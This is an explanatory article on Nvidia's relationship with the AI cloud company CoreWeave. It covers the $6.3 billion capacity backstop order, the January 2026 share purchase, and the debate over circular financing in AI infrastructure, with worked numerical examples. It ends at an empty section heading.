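# Nvidia's capacity purchases from CoreWeave and the circular-financing debate

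## How Nvidia and CoreWeave are connected

CoreWeave is an American cloud computing company that rents out computers for artificial intelligence (AI). Its computers run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. Nvidia, the main seller of GPUs, supplies them. Nvidia also owns CoreWeave shares and rents computing capacity from it. Under an order initially valued at $6.3 billion, which runs to April 2032, Nvidia has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to other customers. In January 2026, Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares. Because CoreWeave spends heavily on Nvidia's chips, critics charge that Nvidia is propping up demand for its own products.

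### What CoreWeave sells

Former commodities traders founded CoreWeave in 2017 to mine cryptocurrency with GPUs. They later began renting out the chips, and demand for AI computing made rentals the whole business. A customer rents access to a cluster, a set of servers holding hundreds or thousands of GPUs, linked by fast cabling so they can work together on one job. CoreWeave supplies the data center space, power, cooling, and software that schedules the work and detects failing parts.

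People in the industry call companies like CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda neoclouds. Neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips, while the older cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) sell storage, databases and general computing to businesses of all kinds. CoreWeave's end customers, the companies that use its capacity for their own work, include Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

Most of CoreWeave's customers sign take-or-pay contracts, which require them to pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it. In the prospectus for its March 2025 initial public offering, CoreWeave reported 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion. About 96 percent of that revenue came from committed contracts, and 62 percent came from Microsoft.

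### Why the chips come before the money

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a representative 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that, about $5.5 billion, is for IT equipment, and the rest is for real estate and power infrastructure. CoreWeave has leased most of its data centers, so equipment is an even larger share of what it must buy.

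CoreWeave has to install servers before a customer can use them, and it then collects the rent monthly. Its contracts in 2024 ran for about four years on average. Customers typically paid 15 to 25 percent of the contract's value in advance, and CoreWeave estimated that even with that money it needed about two and a half years to recover its outlay. Suppose a batch of servers costs $1 billion and brings in $400 million a year after power, staff and the lease on the building. With no advance payment, CoreWeave would need two and a half years to recover the $1 billion, and longer once it pays interest. Its profit has to come from the last part of the contract and from whatever the chips can earn afterwards.

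It is hard to know how much the chips can earn afterwards. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips roughly every year, which lowers what customers will pay for older chips. Van Nieuwerburgh lists obsolescence and uncertain resale values among the risks to investors in AI data centers, along with construction delays and dependence on a few tenants. CoreWeave depended heavily on one customer, which provided well over half of its 2024 revenue.

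CoreWeave could not have paid for its growth out of income. In 2024 it spent $8.7 billion on property and equipment, more than four times its revenue. Most of the difference came from lenders, who took its chips and customer contracts as security.

### Why Nvidia might want a CoreWeave

Nvidia's largest buyers are also its competitors. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at more than $400 billion in 2025 and a projected total of over $800 billion in 2026, a good part of it spent on Nvidia's products. Four of the five also design their own AI chips. Alphabet's Google has tensor processing units, Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia, and Meta has MTIA. When one of these companies moves a job to its own chips, it no longer needs Nvidia GPUs for that job, and even the possibility of moving gives it bargaining power.

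CoreWeave does not design its own chips, and when it went public, every GPU in its data centers came from Nvidia. A healthy group of neoclouds such as CoreWeave therefore gives Nvidia more buyers, each with less bargaining power, and a way to reach AI developers without going through a rival chip designer. Neoclouds also help Nvidia showcase new products early. CoreWeave was among the first cloud companies to offer Blackwell systems, in early 2025.

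This argument is inferred from Nvidia's incentives. Selling to a neocloud like CoreWeave reduces Nvidia's dependence on the big buyers but doesn't end it, because Microsoft and Meta rent from CoreWeave and so account indirectly for part of its demand for Nvidia's chips. If Microsoft found that its own chips worked well enough, it could let its CoreWeave contracts lapse, just as it could cut its direct orders from Nvidia.

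### Who pays whom

Goods and money pass between CoreWeave and the other parties in six main ways.

| From | To | What moves | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | CoreWeave | GPUs and networking equipment, often inside another firm's servers | The purchase price |
| CoreWeave | Nvidia, or a server maker that has bought from Nvidia | The purchase price | Chips and finished servers |
| Nvidia | CoreWeave | Cash | New CoreWeave shares |
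| Nvidia | CoreWeave | Payments for capacity | Computing for Nvidia's own use, or capacity nobody else has taken |
| Lenders | CoreWeave | Loans | Interest, repayment and a claim on assets |
| End customers | CoreWeave | Rent | Use of the computing capacity |

Sales through server makers can obscure the connection between Nvidia and CoreWeave. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro buy GPUs from Nvidia, build them into racks and sell the racks to customers such as CoreWeave. Nvidia's direct customer is then the server maker, even though CoreWeave ultimately pays for the chips and uses them in its data centers.

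Nvidia rents computing from CoreWeave to design chips and train models, as any other customer would. Separately, under the backstop in its $6.3 billion order, Nvidia must pay for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others. Nvidia owes nothing under the backstop if CoreWeave sells everything, so a payment would reflect a shortage of other customers rather than Nvidia's own need for computing.

Usually, an end customer signs a contract with CoreWeave, a lender advances money against that contract, and CoreWeave spends the loan on servers. Nvidia is paid around the time the chips are delivered, while the lender waits years for the customer's rent to pay off the loan. As a chip seller, Nvidia therefore carries little of the risk that the customer stops paying, but it takes on some of that risk as a CoreWeave shareholder and as the buyer of unsold capacity.

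### The relationship up to 2025

Nvidia invested about $100 million in CoreWeave in a private funding round in April 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier, and GPUs were scarce. The sum was small for Nvidia. CoreWeave probably benefited more from having Nvidia as a shareholder than from the cash, because investors considering a former cryptocurrency miner would want to know that it would get the chips.

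CoreWeave had hoped to sell 49 million shares at between $47 and $55 each in its March 2025 flotation, but it sold 37.5 million at $40 and raised $1.5 billion. Nvidia ordered $250 million of shares at that price, a sixth of the offering. Nobody can know whether CoreWeave would have completed the sale without that order, or at what price, but Nvidia was giving the company new financial support in addition to keeping its earlier investment.

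Nvidia disclosed that it held 24.2 million CoreWeave shares at the end of March 2025, about 7 percent of the company's publicly traded class A stock. They were worth about $970 million at the IPO price. The share price roughly quadrupled over the next three months, and by the end of June the stake was worth nearly $4 billion.

Nvidia's share purchases before 2026, of $100 million and $250 million, would together have covered about two weeks of CoreWeave's 2024 capital expenditure. They can therefore account directly for only a small fraction of the chips that CoreWeave bought. If Nvidia's backing mattered more than that, it did so by making others more willing to invest in CoreWeave and lend to it.

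### Vendor financing and circular financing

Vendor financing is a supplier's loan, investment or guarantee that helps a customer buy its products. The practice is old and mostly unremarkable. Carmakers lend drivers the price of a car, for example, and aircraft manufacturers guarantee airlines' debt. The supplier makes a sale it might otherwise have lost or waited for, but takes on the risk that the customer cannot pay.

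Circular financing describes deals in which a supplier's money or guarantees support a customer whose spending returns to the supplier as sales. It overlaps heavily with vendor financing, but people who use that term are usually thinking of the customer's need for credit, while those who say "circular financing" are asking how much of the supplier's revenue comes from its own support. Brian Judge gives two examples from the AI industry in an essay published by interest.co.nz. In one, a chipmaker invests in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on chips. In the other, a cloud company invests in a startup, which then pays the company to use its servers.

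When Nvidia buys shares from CoreWeave, CoreWeave pays for GPUs, and some of the same dollars may return to Nvidia. With a guarantee, a lender who trusts Nvidia's promise advances the cash, and the lender's money reaches Nvidia as revenue. Nvidia pays nothing unless the guarantee is called. Guarantees are therefore easy to overlook, and a total of Nvidia's cash investments will understate its support for CoreWeave.

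A circular deal involves real chips that change hands and are used for computing under enforceable contracts, so it differs from a fictitious sale, which lacks either genuine goods or a genuine obligation to pay.

### The Federal Reserve's account

The US Federal Reserve discussed circular financing in its Financial Stability Report of November 13, 2026. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese-language summary for the business outlet Yicai, the Fed says that GPU makers often help AI companies buy their chips by guaranteeing the residual value of GPUs used as loan collateral. Under such a guarantee, the chipmaker makes up the difference if the chips turn out to be worth less than an agreed amount. These loans tie large cloud companies and chip designers to smaller firms, and the large companies frequently buy shares in those firms too. The Fed calls the resulting dynamic "circular financing."

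Nvidia's dealings with CoreWeave fit the Fed's description fairly well. Nvidia owns CoreWeave shares, but its promise in the $6.3 billion order covers unsold capacity, whereas the Fed described a promise about the value of the chips. A lender would welcome either promise because both limit how far the value of its collateral can fall.

According to 樊, the Fed worries that these companies may be far more exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. If demand for AI computing dropped, for example, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its CoreWeave shares would lose value, and CoreWeave would have more unsold capacity for Nvidia to buy, all in the same few months.

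The Fed also tried to measure wider commitments. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the previous five editions had no section on data center leverage. The new section covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The Fed counted more than $1 trillion in leases these companies had signed that had not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Such arrangements let a company with strong credit support a weaker project "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the stronger company.

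Investors can lose track of who would bear the losses. Lichtenberg notes that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt vehicles hold the riskier slices of data center debt, and that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data center developers, utilities and related borrowers. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in a speech in Milan on November 16 that this opacity can worsen selloffs when sentiment turns, "as it is hard to know where risk resides."

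The $3 trillion figure is a poor measure of circular financing because most of it consists of the seven companies' own leases and orders. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found this in *How to Read an AI Headline* by rebuilding the total from the companies' filings. Guarantees for other companies, the kind of support Nvidia gives CoreWeave, made up only about 4 percent, which would be around $120 billion of the $3 trillion. The Fed also cautioned that the amounts are undiscounted and not directly comparable with debt.

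The European Central Bank's half-yearly *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned in its foreword that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge." The Fed was asking who would bear the losses if demand fell short, whereas the ECB doubts that anyone can judge the level of demand from sales figures. Nvidia counts a GPU sold to CoreWeave as revenue whether an end customer has already reserved it for four years or CoreWeave bought it in the hope of finding a customer.

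## What Nvidia agreed to buy under the $6.3 billion order

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay for any of the covered capacity that CoreWeave can't rent to other customers. Nvidia's bill could be anything from zero to roughly $6.3 billion, although news reports often describe the agreement as a $6.3 billion purchase. Nvidia is taking on part of the risk that CoreWeave runs when it installs GPUs without a customer, because CoreWeave has to pay for the chips, the building and the power even if nobody rents them.

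### The terms CoreWeave announced

Nvidia and CoreWeave have had a master services agreement since April 2023, the month Nvidia first invested in CoreWeave. This kind of agreement sets general rules, such as how the customer pays and what happens if the service fails, and the customer buys specific services through separate order forms. The companies signed a new order form under the 2023 agreement on September 9, 2025, and CoreWeave disclosed it in a regulatory filing on September 15.

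Through April 13, 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's own customers do not take. CoreWeave gave the order an "initial value" of $6.3 billion but did not explain in the filing what "initial" meant. The value might rise if the companies add capacity to the order, or fall as other customers rent capacity it already covers.

Nvidia's obligation applies only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity and keeps the service available. The backstop therefore protects CoreWeave against a shortage of customers but not against delays in opening data centers, which are a real problem for the company. On CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), two months after the order, chief executive Michael Intrator said that an outside developer had fallen behind schedule on a large site, and CoreWeave cut its forecast of capital spending for the year to between $12 billion and $14 billion. The customer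 waiting for that site accepted a later start and kept the full value of its contract. If Nvidia had been backing the site, it would have owed nothing until the capacity was available.

The contract also allows termination for breach or insolvency. CoreWeave could therefore lose its guaranteed buyer when its other income had failed and it most needed one. US bankruptcy courts often refuse to enforce clauses that end a contract merely because one side has gone bankrupt, so Nvidia might not be able to end the contract immediately. CoreWeave's creditors still could not be sure of keeping the backstop.

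The order lasts about six years and seven months, compared with four years for CoreWeave's typical customer contract, so the backstop can outlast the first contract on a batch of chips. If a customer left in 2030 and no other customer took the covered capacity, Nvidia would have to pay for those aging GPUs until April 2032.

### How investors and reporters read the order

CoreWeave's shares rose 8 percent on the day of the filing. In *CoreWeave, Nvidia sign $6.3 billion cloud computing capacity order*, Varghese reported for Reuters that Barclays analysts saw the agreement as a backstop. They thought it would ease investors' worries about whether CoreWeave could fill its data centers beyond its two largest customers, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also welcomed Nvidia's extra spending as a healthy diversification.

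Barclays' two views are hard to reconcile. Nvidia spends more under the backstop only when other customers take less, so it would become one of CoreWeave's big customers only in a year when CoreWeave had failed to find enough others. The order could still help CoreWeave diversify indirectly, because Nvidia's backing lets the company install capacity before it has a large customer and then rent that capacity out in small pieces.

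Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) opens by reporting that Nvidia had agreed to buy cloud services of that value, and gives the condition about excess capacity in the next paragraph. Under this backstop, Nvidia's bill shrinks each time another customer takes some of the covered capacity. The article's first sentence alone could make the order look like the five-year, $11.9 billion contract OpenAI signed with CoreWeave in March 2025, but OpenAI owes the full amount on CoreWeave's usual take-or-pay terms.

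### What Nvidia would pay

In simplified form, Nvidia's bill for any month is:

**payment = price × max(0, covered capacity − capacity sold to others)**

The price is the monthly charge for one unit of capacity, such as one GPU. "Max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets, so the bill cannot fall below zero. Suppose the order covered 10,000 GPUs at $1,500 a month each. If other customers rented 9,000 of them, Nvidia would pay $1.5 million a month for the remaining 1,000. If they rented all 10,000, Nvidia would pay nothing.

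The same method gives a rough idea of how much Nvidia might pay under the real order, though it requires some invented assumptions. Suppose that Nvidia would pay $6.3 billion if CoreWeave found no other customers, and that the covered capacity is available from the day of signing and spread evenly over the term. Nvidia would then owe at most about $0.96 billion a year.

| Share of covered capacity sold to others | Nvidia's bill per year | Nvidia's bill to April 2032 |
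|---|---|---|
| None | $956 million | $6.3 billion |
| 50 percent | $478 million | $3.15 billion |
| 90 percent | $96 million | $630 million |
| All | Nothing | Nothing |

Sales would vary over the six years. If CoreWeave sold all the covered capacity until April 2030 and half of it over the last two years, the backstop would cost Nvidia nothing until April 2030 and about $956 million after that.

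Nvidia's bill is also larger than its loss, because it gets computing for its money. If it paid $96 million for capacity in a year when it would have rented $40 million of computing anyway, its support for CoreWeave would be worth about $56 million.

Nvidia could easily afford the worst case. It reported net income of $59.7 billion for the three months to July 26, 2026, in its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). At that rate, a full year's bill with no outside customers would equal about a day and a half of profit.

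### Capacity that CoreWeave can take back

Nvidia had a use for CoreWeave's computers before the backstop existed. Intrator said on the November 2025 call that Nvidia runs MLPerf, an industry test of how fast hardware handles AI work, on GPUs that CoreWeave supplies. Nvidia also rents cloud computing from various suppliers to develop its own AI models and self-driving software.

The new order mixes ordinary rental of this kind with the backstop. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said on the call that the company reserves the covered capacity for Nvidia but can interrupt Nvidia's use and resell the capacity to others. In the September filing, Nvidia instead takes whatever capacity remains after other customers. Under the simplified formula, Nvidia pays the same amount in both cases, because it pays for what nobody else has rented.

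They differ in what Nvidia receives. A company with a reservation can use the GPUs until CoreWeave asks for them back. That would suit some of Nvidia's work, such as training models, because engineers can save a half-trained model and resume later. It would not suit a service that has to answer customers at all hours. According to Bloomberg, Nvidia said the agreement guarantees that AI computing capacity will be in place when needed. That is a fair description of what CoreWeave's other customers get, but Nvidia could lose its own capacity just when demand is strongest.

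Agrawal said that the arrangement lets CoreWeave profitably serve smaller customers, such as fast-growing AI labs that want short contracts and small upfront commitments. If a startup wanted 500 GPUs for eight months, CoreWeave would normally be reluctant to buy them, because the rent would cover only a fraction of their cost and the startup might not renew. If the GPUs are part of the Nvidia order, CoreWeave can rent them to the startup and then return them to Nvidia until it finds another customer. Intrator said that Nvidia would "fully underwrite the economics."

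CoreWeave has an interest in presenting the order as a service to startups, but the problem it describes is real. The company warned in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter that it expects to commit substantial money to new sites, including long-term power contracts, before it has customers for them. If it misjudged demand, it would be paying for unused space.

The same filing shows little sign that pay-as-you-go customers had become important by then. Committed contracts provided 98 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as a year earlier, leaving about $42 million from pay-as-you-go customers. Short contracts can also count as committed, though, so the 98 percent may include revenue from the startups Agrawal had in mind.

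Agrawal went further and said that the contract eliminates "any utilization risks" for CoreWeave. The contract removes that risk only for the capacity it covers, and only once CoreWeave has delivered it, so CoreWeave still bears the risk of construction delays.

### Nvidia's general terms for AI clouds

In its July 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia described a group of such deals, which it calls AI cloud agreements. The cloud company buys Nvidia's data center products, and Nvidia commits to rent cloud services from it. The cloud company can stop providing the service to Nvidia without Nvidia's consent and sell it to other customers at better rates. Nvidia's commitment falls as those customers use the capacity and as Nvidia uses it for its own research. In some circumstances, Nvidia takes a share of what the cloud company earns from the other customers.

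The CoreWeave order is probably among the AI cloud agreements, which had a combined value of $36 billion, although Nvidia named no cloud company in this passage. Eight months earlier, Agrawal had described the same right to interrupt and resell, and Nvidia gave the same purpose of reaching startups and other AI developers. Nvidia may instead count CoreWeave under a separate heading for cloud services that support its own research, but that heading fits Nvidia's ordinary rentals better than it fits a backstop.

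If it does, two of the general terms add to what CoreWeave has explained. The first links Nvidia's promise to its sales, since Nvidia describes the cloud company's purchase of Nvidia products and Nvidia's commitment to rent as parts of the same agreement. CoreWeave's September announcement contained no promise to buy chips in return for the backstop. CoreWeave's customers had specified Nvidia GPUs in their contracts, so such a promise was hardly necessary.

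The other addition is the revenue share, which CoreWeave did not mention on its November call. If the order includes one, the simple formula leaves out some of Nvidia's income. In the earlier example, with 90 percent of capacity sold, outside customers would rent about $860 million of capacity a year. If Nvidia took an illustrative 5 percent of that, it would receive $43 million, almost half of the $96 million it was paying. With all the capacity sold, it would pay nothing and collect about $48 million, so it would earn money from the guarantee in good years, much as an insurer does from premiums.

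### Why the backstop resembles a put option

A put option gives its holder the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. A farmer who buys one on wheat can sell at the fixed price if the market price falls below it, or at the market price if that is higher. Whoever granted the option bears the loss when prices fall.

Suppose Nvidia has agreed to pay CoreWeave $2.00 an hour for each covered GPU. If a startup offers $2.50, CoreWeave can interrupt Nvidia's use and take the better offer. If the best outside offer is $1.50, CoreWeave would rather leave the GPU with Nvidia, which would then be paying $2.00 for computing it could rent elsewhere for $1.50. CoreWeave gets whichever price is higher, less any share of the revenue it owes Nvidia.

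This example assumes that CoreWeave can turn down the $1.50. Nvidia's general terms suggest that it can, because they describe selling to others at better rates as optional for the cloud company. The September filing is less clear because it refers to "unsold" capacity, and a GPU may not count as unsold if CoreWeave refused an offer for it. Nvidia is insuring CoreWeave against empty data centers in either case, but against falling rents only if CoreWeave can refuse reasonable offers.

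The difference would matter most toward the end of the term. Suppose the market rent for a covered GPU starts at $2.50 and falls by 15 percent a year, while Nvidia's price stays at $2.00. The market rent would be about $2.13 in the second year, $1.81 in the third and $1.11 in the sixth. From the third year on, CoreWeave would earn more by selling the capacity to Nvidia, even if plenty of other customers were willing to rent it at the lower market price. An option to sell at a fixed price is worth more when the asset loses value quickly, as older GPUs tend to do.

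Rents had not fallen that fast for CoreWeave by late 2025. Intrator said on the November call that a customer renting more than 10,000 H100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, had renewed two quarters early at within 5 percent of the original price. This was one contract, chosen by a chief executive who wanted to reassure investors, but it shows that at least one large customer did not consider its older chips obsolete. With rents near that level, CoreWeave would have had little reason to use the option.

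Unused GPU time cannot be stored and sold later, so the backstop works like a series of small options, one for each period until April 2032. CoreWeave could sell all its capacity to outside customers in 2027, rely on Nvidia to buy what it can't sell in 2028, and find outside customers again in 2029.

### How much capacity the order covers

Some comparisons with CoreWeave's size suggest that Nvidia committed to much less than a literal duty to buy the company's unsold capacity, which would have no limit.

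CoreWeave measures its data center capacity in electric power. It had about 590 megawatts active at the end of September 2025, up from about 470 three months earlier, and earned revenue of $1.4 billion in the quarter. That is roughly $10.6 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the $0.96 billion a year in the even-spread example would pay for about 90 megawatts.

Intrator said on the same call that CoreWeave had contracted for 2.9 gigawatts of power and that more than 1 gigawatt of it was still available to sell. Most of that would come online over the following one to two years. If the order covered all of this capacity and CoreWeave built it but found no customers, Nvidia would owe more than $10 billion a year in rent and would pass $6.3 billion in a little over seven months. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion and a term of more than six years, so it can hardly have been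 meant to cover all the unsold capacity. Agrawal's description of the capacity as "contracted and reserved" for Nvidia also suggests that the order covers a specific block of GPUs.

The 90-megawatt figure is a rough estimate, because Nvidia may be paying more or less than CoreWeave's average customer and the newest chips earn more per megawatt. Even at twice that figure, the order would cover less than a fifth of the power CoreWeave had yet to sell.

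The $6.3 billion order is a modest part of CoreWeave's future revenue. It would be about 11 percent of the $55.6 billion backlog that CoreWeave (2025) reported for the end of September 2025. Gerut (2026), in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, put the backlog at $104 billion by August 2026, which would make the order about 6 percent.

### What the backlog reveals about expected sales

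CoreWeave counts the Nvidia order in its backlog. Companies also report a stricter figure, remaining performance obligations (RPO), under accounting rules. CoreWeave's backlog is its RPO plus other revenue it expects "under committed customer contracts," according to the definition reprinted by StorageNewsletter (2025).

Agrawal explained that accounting rules require CoreWeave to exclude from RPO any Nvidia capacity it expects to resell. The order was therefore in the backlog but largely absent from RPO. Intrator put RPO at $50 billion, up to about $5.6 billion less than the backlog. The difference is close to the value of the order, which is consistent with most of the order being excluded, although allowances for late deliveries and service credits could account for some of the difference.

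In November 2025, CoreWeave therefore expected to sell most of the capacity to other customers and have Nvidia pay for only a small part. This is a management estimate, and managers of fast-growing companies tend to be optimistic about sales. But CoreWeave had no obvious reason to exaggerate, because a more optimistic estimate made the RPO figure smaller.

Including the order in the backlog also made CoreWeave look less dependent on its largest customer. Agrawal said no customer accounted for more than about 35 percent of the backlog, down from about 85 percent at the start of the year. If CoreWeave counted the Nvidia order at its full $6.3 billion, removing it would raise the largest customer's share to about 39 percent. Most of the decline therefore came from other contracts, including new ones with Meta and OpenAI.

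### Whether Nvidia has had to buy anything

No public record shows that Nvidia has had to buy capacity under the backstop. The evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that any payments up to mid-2026 were small.

CoreWeave must disclose customers that provide at least 10 percent of its revenue, though it identifies them only by letter. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers passed that threshold, providing 45 percent and 20 percent of its $2.08 billion in revenue, or about $935 million and $416 million. If the order is spread evenly over its term, Nvidia would pay $239 million under the backstop in a quarter with no outside sales. That would be 11.5 percent of revenue, enough to require disclosure, but both listed customers paid well above that amount. OpenAI is more likely than Nvidia to be the second customer, since its $11.9 billion contract alone averages nearly $600 million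 a quarter over five years.

If Nvidia was neither of these customers, it paid CoreWeave less than $208 million in the quarter, including rent for computing it wanted anyway. That is less than the full quarterly bill would be if the $6.3 billion were spread evenly over the order's term, but it could still include a substantial payment under the order. CoreWeave may also not have delivered much of the covered capacity yet, so a small payment would not be evidence of either strong or weak demand.

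In August 2026, Intrator described CoreWeave's capacity as "sold out," as Gerut reported, and the company's revenue had more than doubled. CoreWeave could truthfully call itself sold out even if Nvidia was paying for part of that capacity, because the covered capacity belongs to Nvidia until CoreWeave resells it.

Nvidia's own figures support the same conclusion but don't prove it. Its July 2026 report includes a schedule of payments under the AI cloud agreements, which shows a dash for the rest of the fiscal year ending in January 2027 and $6 billion for the following year. If the schedule includes the CoreWeave order, Nvidia had no significant payment due for it in the second half of 2026. But the schedule is in whole billions, and half a year of the order would cost about half a billion dollars even with no outside customers, so the dash might only reflect rounding.

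### The terms that remain secret

Neither the September filing nor the November call gave the price Nvidia would pay, the number or type of GPUs in the order, or the data centers that would house them. The contract may be partly public. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, a list of the company's material contracts, includes a 15-page master services agreement that CoreWeave attached to a quarterly report after removing passages it considered confidential. The list does not name the customer, so the agreement may or may not be Nvidia's.

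The price matters more than the other missing details. If Nvidia pays only for CoreWeave's power, staff and rent, CoreWeave would still lose money on the chips whenever it used the backstop, so it would have a strong incentive to find other customers. If the price also covers the chips and a profit, as Intrator's remark about underwriting the economics implies, CoreWeave could buy GPUs for the covered capacity without worrying much about whether other customers wanted them.

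## What the $2 billion share purchase added

In January 2026 Nvidia bought 22,935,780 new class A shares from CoreWeave at $87.20 each, for a total of $2 billion. The purchase gave CoreWeave cash, whereas the backstop had brought it no money when the companies signed it. The $2 billion was half a billion dollars more than CoreWeave had raised in its initial public offering ten months earlier.

### The terms of the sale

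CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, reports that the two companies signed the purchase agreement and completed the sale on Friday, January 23. They announced it the following Monday.

CoreWeave created these shares for the sale, so the $2 billion went to the company. If Nvidia had bought existing shares on the stock exchange, the money would have gone to the sellers, and CoreWeave would have had nothing extra to spend on servers. Issuing new shares left CoreWeave's other shareholders each owning a slightly smaller part of the business.

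CoreWeave's shares closed at around $93 that Friday, so Nvidia paid roughly 6 percent less than the market price. Modest discounts are common in private placements, which are sales negotiated outside the stock market with a chosen buyer. The buyer takes a large block at once, and US rules restrict how soon it can resell the shares to the public.

The discount suggests that Nvidia didn't overpay for the shares as a way to give its customer extra money. Jane Street, a trading firm that also rents computing from CoreWeave, soon paid more than Nvidia had. It bought about $1 billion of new shares in April at $109 each, according to CoreWeave's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which was sent to shareholders before the annual meeting.

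### How much of CoreWeave Nvidia owns

After the purchase, Nvidia held 47,213,353 CoreWeave shares on January 23, or 11.5 percent of the class A stock, according to its ownership filing, *Schedule 13G/A* (2026). That was nearly double the 24.2 million shares it held in March 2025. Press reports put the new stake anywhere from about 11 to 13 percent. Some of the higher figures may come from an old share count. Leaving the new shares out of CoreWeave's total, for example, gives about 12.2 percent.

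Nvidia owns less than 11.5 percent of the whole company, because that figure leaves out the class B shares that CoreWeave's founders hold, which do not trade on the exchange. The *Proxy Statement* lists 443 million class A and 100 million class B shares as of April 15. Nvidia's 47.2 million shares were then about 8.7 percent of all shares and 10.7 percent of class A, down from 11.5 percent because CoreWeave had issued more stock.

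Nvidia's share of the vote is even smaller. Each class B share carries ten votes and each class A share carries one, so Nvidia had 3.3 percent of the votes in April, while CoreWeave's directors and executives together controlled 72 percent. Nvidia also certified that it did not hold the shares in order to influence control of the company. Its power over CoreWeave comes mostly from supplying every GPU in CoreWeave's data centers, and it had that power before it bought the new shares.

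### The plan for 5 gigawatts

Along with the sale, the companies announced a "collaboration framework" to speed up CoreWeave's construction of more than 5 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2030. At the end of September 2025, a few months before the announcement, CoreWeave had about 0.59 gigawatts running, less than an eighth of the target.

The joint press release published by CoreWeave (2026) lists what the companies "intend to" do. Only the share sale was complete.

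| Part of the announcement | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia buys $2 billion of shares | Binding and completed |
| CoreWeave builds more than 5 gigawatts by 2030 | A target |
| Nvidia's "financial strength" helps CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings sooner | An intention, with no amount or method given |
| CoreWeave adopts several generations of Nvidia products | An intention, with no quantities or prices given |
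| Nvidia tests CoreWeave's software and works toward recommending it to other customers | An intention |

CoreWeave told investors that the plans depended on further agreements, which "may not be completed" or might have different terms. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised CoreWeave, was also cautious, writing in *CoreWeave $2 billion equity raise and collaboration framework with NVIDIA* that the parties "intend to" carry out the plans. The trade publication Capacity was less careful, reporting in *Nvidia throws CoreWeave £2bn lifeline, Huang blasts critics* (2026) that CoreWeave "has agreed to deploy and operate" more than 5 gigawatts. The companies announced no binding terms, though the framework may contain some that they kept private. The published terms don't entitle Nvidia to any of its money back if CoreWeave builds, for example, only 3 gigawatts by 2030.

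Nvidia's help with land, power and buildings could be worth more than the shares. A developer considering a data center for a heavily indebted tenant will worry about the rent. If Nvidia guaranteed CoreWeave's rent, the developer might go ahead, and Nvidia would pay only if CoreWeave defaulted. As of January, the companies had not said whether the help would take this form.

CoreWeave's GPUs already all came from Nvidia, but the product plans also cover other hardware. Besides Rubin, the generation of Nvidia's computing platform after Blackwell, they include Vera, a central processing unit (the general-purpose chip that runs alongside the GPUs), and BlueField storage systems. A cloud company can buy central processors from Intel or AMD and storage from many suppliers. If CoreWeave buys both from Nvidia, Nvidia earns more from each data center even when the number of GPUs stays the same.

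The software plan could give CoreWeave a new source of income. Nvidia publishes reference architectures, which are blueprints that cloud companies and other businesses follow when they build AI systems. If Nvidia included CoreWeave's scheduling and monitoring programs in those blueprints, CoreWeave could sell the programs to companies that don't rent its computers.

### How the shares and the backstop work at each stage

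CoreWeave gets help from the two arrangements at different times, and Nvidia takes different risks.

| Stage | Shares | Backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | CoreWeave receives $2 billion | CoreWeave receives nothing |
| Construction | CoreWeave can spend the money | Nvidia owes nothing until the capacity is ready |
| All covered capacity rented to others | Nvidia gains if the share price rises | Nvidia pays nothing |
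| Some covered capacity unsold | CoreWeave owes Nvidia nothing, but the share price may fall | Nvidia pays for the unsold capacity and can use it |
| Insolvency | Nvidia collects only what creditors leave | Nvidia may be able to end the order |

The $2 billion from the share sale helps most at the beginning, when CoreWeave is buying equipment that does not yet earn rent. CoreWeave owes no interest on the money and never has to repay it. A loan of the same size at an illustrative 10 percent would require $200 million a year in interest.

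If CoreWeave failed, Nvidia and other shareholders would be paid only after lenders and other creditors, often with nothing left for them. Because shareholders take losses first, share capital makes a company safer to lend to.

The backstop helps CoreWeave later than the share purchase does, and only with the covered capacity. It can also end early, because either company can terminate an order on 30 days' notice of a breach, according to the *Proxy Statement*. Nvidia has no similar way to take back the $2 billion and can only sell the shares to someone else.

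In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia paid CoreWeave $2 billion for shares, more than 33 times the $59.6 million it paid under their services agreement and all the orders attached to it. Those orders included computing for Nvidia's own work.

The $59.6 million also sets a much lower limit on any backstop payments in that quarter than CoreWeave's list of large customers does. If the order were spread evenly and there were no outside customers, Nvidia would owe $239 million a quarter, about four times as much. Nvidia's payments had averaged about $82 million a quarter in 2025, so they fell after the companies agreed on the backstop. Some bills may have been outstanding at the end of March, but Nvidia was clearly not supporting CoreWeave's revenue with large payments under the order in early 2026.

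### Why $2 billion and $6.3 billion do not make $8.3 billion

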